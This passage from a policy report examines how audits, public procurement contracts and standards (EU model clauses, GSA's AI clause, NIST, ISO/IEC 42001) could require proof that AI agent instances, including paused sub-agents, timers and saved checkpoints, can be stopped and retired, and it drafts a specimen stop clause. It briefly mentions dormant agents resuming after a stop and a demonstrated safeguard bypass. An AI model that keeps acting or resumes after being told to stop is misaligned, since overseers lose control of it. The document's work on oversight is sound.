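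Illinois has gone further with a different group of companies, large AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires them to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in January 2028. Similar laws in California and New York do not require them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Most of the Illinois duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, as Wilson Sonsini explains, so the law would not cover an employer merely because it uses agents to screen CVs.

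The audits might still cover some dormant agents. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of its models. If the developer promised in its framework that it could shut down its internal agents, an auditor could ask for proof. Such a check might have been useful at OpenAI, which found one more version of a model six days after its staff had reported the whole family shut down. But the summary does not mention stop drills or retired instances, so a developer that left them out of its framework might not have to prove anything about them.

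For other companies, the auditor could be an outside firm, an important customer or an internal audit team that does not run the agents. Any of them would need access to the company's systems, because public documents rarely contain the necessary evidence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Records of what agents did were clearly visible in 37, independent checks of the results in 4 and ways to recover from mistakes in 2. The researchers chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the average document is probably less informative. However, companies may have controls that they do not publish.

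### Requirements for proof of retirement

These requirements would give an auditor something definite to test:

- **An instance counts as retired only when no permission it held can cause further action and nobody can load its saved state.** The auditor picks retired entries from the register and asks for evidence of both.
- **Missing evidence keeps an instance off the retired list.** The auditor disconnects one outside service during a drill and checks that the register shows "indeterminate".
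- **Staff check timers, queues and retry lists at the services that hold them.** The auditor plants a timer and a queued test letter that the agent program does not list, and sees whether staff find them.

- **Only a named person can restart suspended work, and only the instances that person selects.** The auditor tries with an ordinary recruiter's account, then asks the named person to restart one reminder and checks that nothing else wakes.
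- **Nobody who runs the agents can change the results of a drill.** The auditor asks the system's administrator to try to edit a failed result.

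## What public buyers and voluntary standards can require

A public body that buys an agent system can put a stop duty in the contract, and the supplier then owes it whether or not the AI Act applies. The Act's duties for recruitment systems begin in December 2027, so a contract signed in January 2027 could give a recruiter a working stop function eleven months earlier. A contract can also define terms that the Act leaves undefined, such as "in use" and "safe state". So far, governments have made little use of these options in their published contract templates.

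### The European model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a template that a public body can attach to a purchase contract. They become binding only when both sides sign, and the Commission describes them as a working document that does not reflect its official position. Their human oversight provisions copy the AI Act almost word for word, including the stop button and the safe state, so they leave the same questions open as the Act does.

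A careful buyer could still use them to cover paused instances, because the buyer fills in the annexes. Annex A describes the "systems or components of systems" that the contract covers, which may include software that would not count as AI under the Act. The buyer could list the sub-agents, the scheduler that sets off the timers and the database that holds the checkpoints. The supplier would then find it hard to argue that a paused instance was outside the system. The buyer can also use Annex F, which is optional, to list technical measures for human oversight, such as blocking paused instances from resuming.

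The template is weakest at the end of a contract. The supplier has to keep the system compliant only until then, and afterwards must hand over the logs but does not have to shut anything down. The supplier must also destroy the buyer's data sets on request and provide evidence of this, but the template defines data sets as those used to develop the system. The CV inside a checkpoint was not used for that, so a supplier could arguably destroy every data set and keep all 150 checkpoints. Data-protection law might still require the supplier to delete the checkpoints.

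Another gap is that the supplier does not have to pass the clauses on to subcontractors. The supplier must document how the system can interact with other AI systems, so the buyer would at least know about the assessment firm's agents. An optional clause on AI registers covers documents about the system but not a list of its instances.

The audit clause is more useful. It lets the buyer inspect the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, and hire an independent auditor. A supplier that does not fix a defect by the buyer's deadline is in default. An inspection could include a stop drill, provided the buyer has used Annex F to specify what the system must do when someone presses stop.

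*No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, a critique of the 2023 version, objects that the clauses by design contain no substantive requirements of their own. They also leave payment and liability to the main contract, so a buyer that wants to withhold money after a failed drill has to provide for that there.

### American contracts for AI

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the US government use, issued a newer and stronger AI clause in the autumn of 2026. It issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets contracting officers use it before GSA completes formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may now suspend use of a large language model (LLM) "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily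 addressed". The new wording makes it easier to stop a system but drops a rough test for when use could resume.

*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, confirms that the clause covers agentic systems as well as chatbots. The clause also overrides a supplier's conflicting terms of service, which removes an obstacle for agencies that buy standard products. If compliance depends on how an agency sets up the system, the contractor must supply the guidance and technical capability needed to comply. Neither Will nor the Wiley alert reports any requirement to cancel timers, block checkpoints or stop sub-agents. An agency could argue that approving a paused recommendation uses the model and is therefore forbidden during a suspension. A supplier might reply that it only has to make the model unavailable.

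GSA also narrowed the duties that contractors must pass on. The June draft applied them to every developer, operator, integrator and service provider in the supply chain, including firms with no direct link to the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called some of these duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. The final clause passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this in a comment that Will quotes: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

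That rule makes sense for protecting data but works poorly for stopping agents. If a US agency ran the CV-screening system, the clause would cover the assessment firm because its instances read applicants' files. It might not cover a company that runs only the timers, because a timer can wake an instance without containing any government data. A stop duty should also apply to any company that can wake an instance.

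The White House budget office's 2025 memoranda bind agencies rather than suppliers. M-25-21, on the use of AI, requires extra safeguards when an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure human oversight of these uses, with a fail-safe where practicable, and must stop any use that does not meet the minimum practices unless they have a waiver. M-25-22, on buying AI, deals more with data rights, competition and dependence on a single supplier. Neither has a rule for sub-agents or saved state, but agencies have good reason to check beforehand that they can shut a system down, since they may have to discontinue it.

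### Guidance that becomes binding when a contract includes it

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency comes closest to addressing agent instances, because it tells government agencies in its decommissioning guidance to shut down each agent's processes and deal with its memory. It also publishes model AI clauses for government contracts. A supplier owes a buyer what the guidance and clauses describe only if the contract includes it. The same is true of three voluntary texts that suppliers often cite as evidence of good practice.

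| Text | What it asks for | What a buyer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use, and people responsible for doing so; an inventory of systems; safe decommissioning | Which instances the stop must reach, and how quickly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Documented processes for operating and monitoring AI, event logs, and a division of responsibilities with suppliers and customers | A test of the product itself |
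| Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI | Limits on agents' tools and permissions, human approval at important points, and ways to take a faulty agent offline | What happens to paused work, and who may restart it |

The first NIST entry comes from MANAGE 2.4 in the framework. Perez cites it, along with the AI Act, as a stop requirement that lacks important details. Its term "deactivate", like "deactivation" in AESIA's guide, is broader than "interrupt", so a contract requiring compliance with MANAGE 2.4 would help a buyer somewhat. But the parties could still argue for months about whether 150 checkpoints were part of the system.

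ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and an auditor can certify a company against it. A buyer may take the certificate as proof that the company's agents stop properly, but a company could have excellent procedures for dealing with faults and still sell a product whose timers go off after a stop.

Singapore's framework is the only one of the three written for agents. It advises limiting an agent's permissions in advance, which would make any later stop easier. Taking an agent offline is less precise, because shutting off an orchestrator this way could leave its sub-agents' timers in place.

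### Ending an agent's authority by contract

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose to build the legal agreement into the software. Their starting point is that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. Their design would work roughly as follows:

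1. An independent registry records each AI system as a legal object and links it to an identified person or company.
2. The parties attach a "smart legal instrument" to it, which is a contract or similar document that software can apply.
3. When the agent tries to act, the software checks the act against the instrument and against the law in force at that moment.
4. Revocation ends the agent's authority. Blycha and colleagues call this the "legal kill switch".

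The third step is the most useful for dormant instances. An instance that paused in March and resumed in June would have to meet the June version of the contract. If the buyer had revoked the instance's authority in May, the software would block its first action.

Sub-agents need a further rule. Blycha and colleagues define an AI agent broadly enough to include one that another agent created, even a copy of itself. A contract could therefore provide that a sub-agent's authority comes only from its parent's and ends when its parent's ends. The login service would have to enforce this by refusing the sub-agent's credentials, because the contract alone cannot disable them. The contract would also need an exception for an agent with a second, independent source of authority, such as the document checker that two departments share.

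None of this binds outsiders, because a contract can generally impose duties only on the parties that agreed to it. An employer and a vendor, for example, cannot oblige a mail company to cancel a letter. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is limited by participants outside it, and they list testing as an open question. As a partial solution for outsiders, they propose that organisations admit only registered agents. That would work for a company that controls its own applicant database, but much less well when an agent browses ordinary websites.

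Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. This distinction helps show how far a contract can go. The vendor can stop the employer's own 196 instances by itself. Stopping the assessment firm's four instances requires agreed rules, which a contract can supply. A contract can do little about agents in open environments beyond blocking their access.

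People who have no contract with an agent's owner must rely on other law. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director or public official could not authorise an agent that may exceed its instructions unless there are measures to limit and revoke its authority. They compare the burden of a precaution with the seriousness of the harm, as courts do in negligence cases. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026, California alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case may show what courts expect of AI developers.

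### A specimen requirement

The clause below is the author's draft, not an official text. A buyer could attach it to a contract or put most of it in Annex F of the European template. The times in it are starting points for negotiation.

1. Scope. This clause covers every agent instance that works on the Buyer's tasks, whether it is running, paused, scheduled or saved, and whoever or whatever started it. It also covers the timers, queues and stores from which an instance can resume.
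2. Register. The Supplier keeps a current register of these instances. On request, it lists within ten minutes every instance from a given run and everything that could wake before a given time.
3. Time to stop. Any user whom the Buyer has authorised may order a stop. The Supplier then prevents all further actions and all resumption, within five minutes on its own systems and thirty minutes on a subcontractor's. By the end of the next working day, it lists every action that took effect after the order.
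4. Drill. Once a year, and after any major change, the Buyer orders a stop on a test copy of the system. The drill includes a timer, an approval from before the stop and at least one subcontractor.
5. Evidence of retirement. Within ten working days of the contract's end, or of an earlier request, the Supplier shows that no permission of a retired instance can cause further action and that no agent program can load its saved state. The Supplier reports missing evidence as missing. This duty continues after the contract ends.
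6. Restart. Only the Buyer's named officer may lift a stop, and only for the instances or classes that the officer selects. Approvals from before the stop no longer count.
7. Subcontractors. The Supplier obtains the same commitments from every firm whose agents work on the Buyer's tasks, and from every firm that holds work those agents have left pending. If a firm refuses, the Supplier may use it only if the Supplier can immediately block its access and prevent its pending work from taking effect.

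The restart clause lets the officer bring instances back in stages. Perez notes that access to Claude Fable 5 returned in stages after it was withdrawn in June 2026, once Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the demonstrated bypass. A buyer could release ten recommendations, check them for the fault, and then decide about the other 140.

### The specimen applied to the CV-screening system

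Suppose the invented employer is a public body that bought its system from a vendor, and the recruiter presses stop at 2:00. By 2:05 the vendor must have blocked all 196 of the employer's own instances, including the 175 dormant ones. A colleague who opens the approval list the next morning cannot wake any instance, and the 25 timers expire without effect. At 2:30 the named officer can restart the reminders about missing documents, so that applicants don't miss a deadline, and leave the scoring off.

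A five-minute deadline may still be too long. If each of the 20 active sub-agents takes one action a minute, they could take 100 more actions before the deadline. That is probably acceptable for scoring CVs, because the employer can discard the scores. If the sub-agents were sending rejection letters, the buyer should insist on a check before each letter instead of a faster stop.

Whether clause 7 covers the four instances at the assessment firm depends on who hired the firm. If the vendor did, the clause requires the firm to accept the same terms, so its instances must stop by 2:30. If one of them returned a low score at 2:10, the firm could still meet its deadline, but the score would be on the list that the employer receives the next day, and the employer could disregard that score.

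If the employer hired the firm separately, the vendor's contract does not cover these instances. The employer needs the same clause in its contract with the firm, and the stop button has to send a second order. The employer might easily miss this, because the vendor could pass every drill under its own contract while the four instances continued.

The firm might also refuse, since it may sell the same assessment to hundreds of employers on standard terms and see no reason to change them for one. The vendor could then use the assessment only with a block that, once someone presses stop, cuts off the firm's access to applicants' files and rejects any scores that arrive later. Those scores would no longer affect the employer's decisions, but the instances could continue processing applicants' data from CVs they had already copied.

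The risk of liability may lead the firm to sign. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that an AI screening vendor had acted as the employer's agent to proceed. A firm that could face such a claim has reason to want to be able to prove when its instances stopped.

The clause has to allow for small suppliers further down the chain. If the assessment firm pays a translation company a few cents per CV, that company will not agree to an annual drill. It does not need to, because a translation that arrives after the stop does no harm if nobody uses it. But a letter mailed after the stop reaches the applicant whatever the employer does. If the mail company will not agree to cancel letters on request, the vendor should hold them in its own queue until the last possible moment.

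### Which buyers could enforce it

Large public buyers have the best chance of getting suppliers to accept their terms, because suppliers want access to their market. GSA planned to add its clause in November 2026 to its Schedule contracts, the standing agreements through which many agencies buy. But even GSA made concessions after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. It narrowed the duties on subcontractors. It also set a cap, equal to 25% of the affected order, on the decommissioning costs a contractor must bear when an agency terminates a contract for cause. If an agency ended a $400,000 order this way and retiring the agents cost $150,000, the contractor would owe at most $100,000 and the agency would have to pay the rest.

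These duties can also raise the buyer's costs and reduce the number of bidders. Under the European Commission template, the supplier gets no extra fee for complying unless the parties agree otherwise, so it will presumably raise its price. The buyer pays for the auditor, and also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for taking part unless the audit finds that the supplier broke its obligations. Small suppliers may not bid. PSC asked GSA for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens, which would be reasonable requests here too. For example, a buyer could require the stop and restart functions from the first day and allow six months for the full register.

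A small town that pays €5,000 a year for a subscription cannot negotiate contract clauses with a large software company. It could buy through a larger authority's agreement, or ask competing suppliers to demonstrate a stop before it chooses between them. The demonstration would take an hour, and a supplier whose paused agents resumed running during it would probably lose the sale.

Many purchases do not need the full clause. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* include a light version for AI that is not high-risk, and a stop requirement could have one too. That version would keep the scope, the block on resuming and the named person who approves a restart. A count of instances could replace the full register, and the supplier's own test report could replace the annual drill. This would be enough for a library whose agents draft catalogue descriptions, if librarians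 check every draft and unfinished work expires within a day.

A buyer should ask for the full clause whenever a dormant instance could reject someone, spend money, publish something or change a live system without a fresh decision by a person. The number of instances is a poor guide, because a single agent that can change a live payment system can do far more harm than a thousand that look for bugs in a copy of some code. Neither system is likely to be high-risk under the AI Act, but a contract can still require the full clause for the payment agent.

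An employer that builds its own agents has no supplier to agree to the clause. It could adopt the same text as an internal policy and have its auditors run the drill. But if it ignored the policy, a rejected applicant would usually have no contract to enforce.
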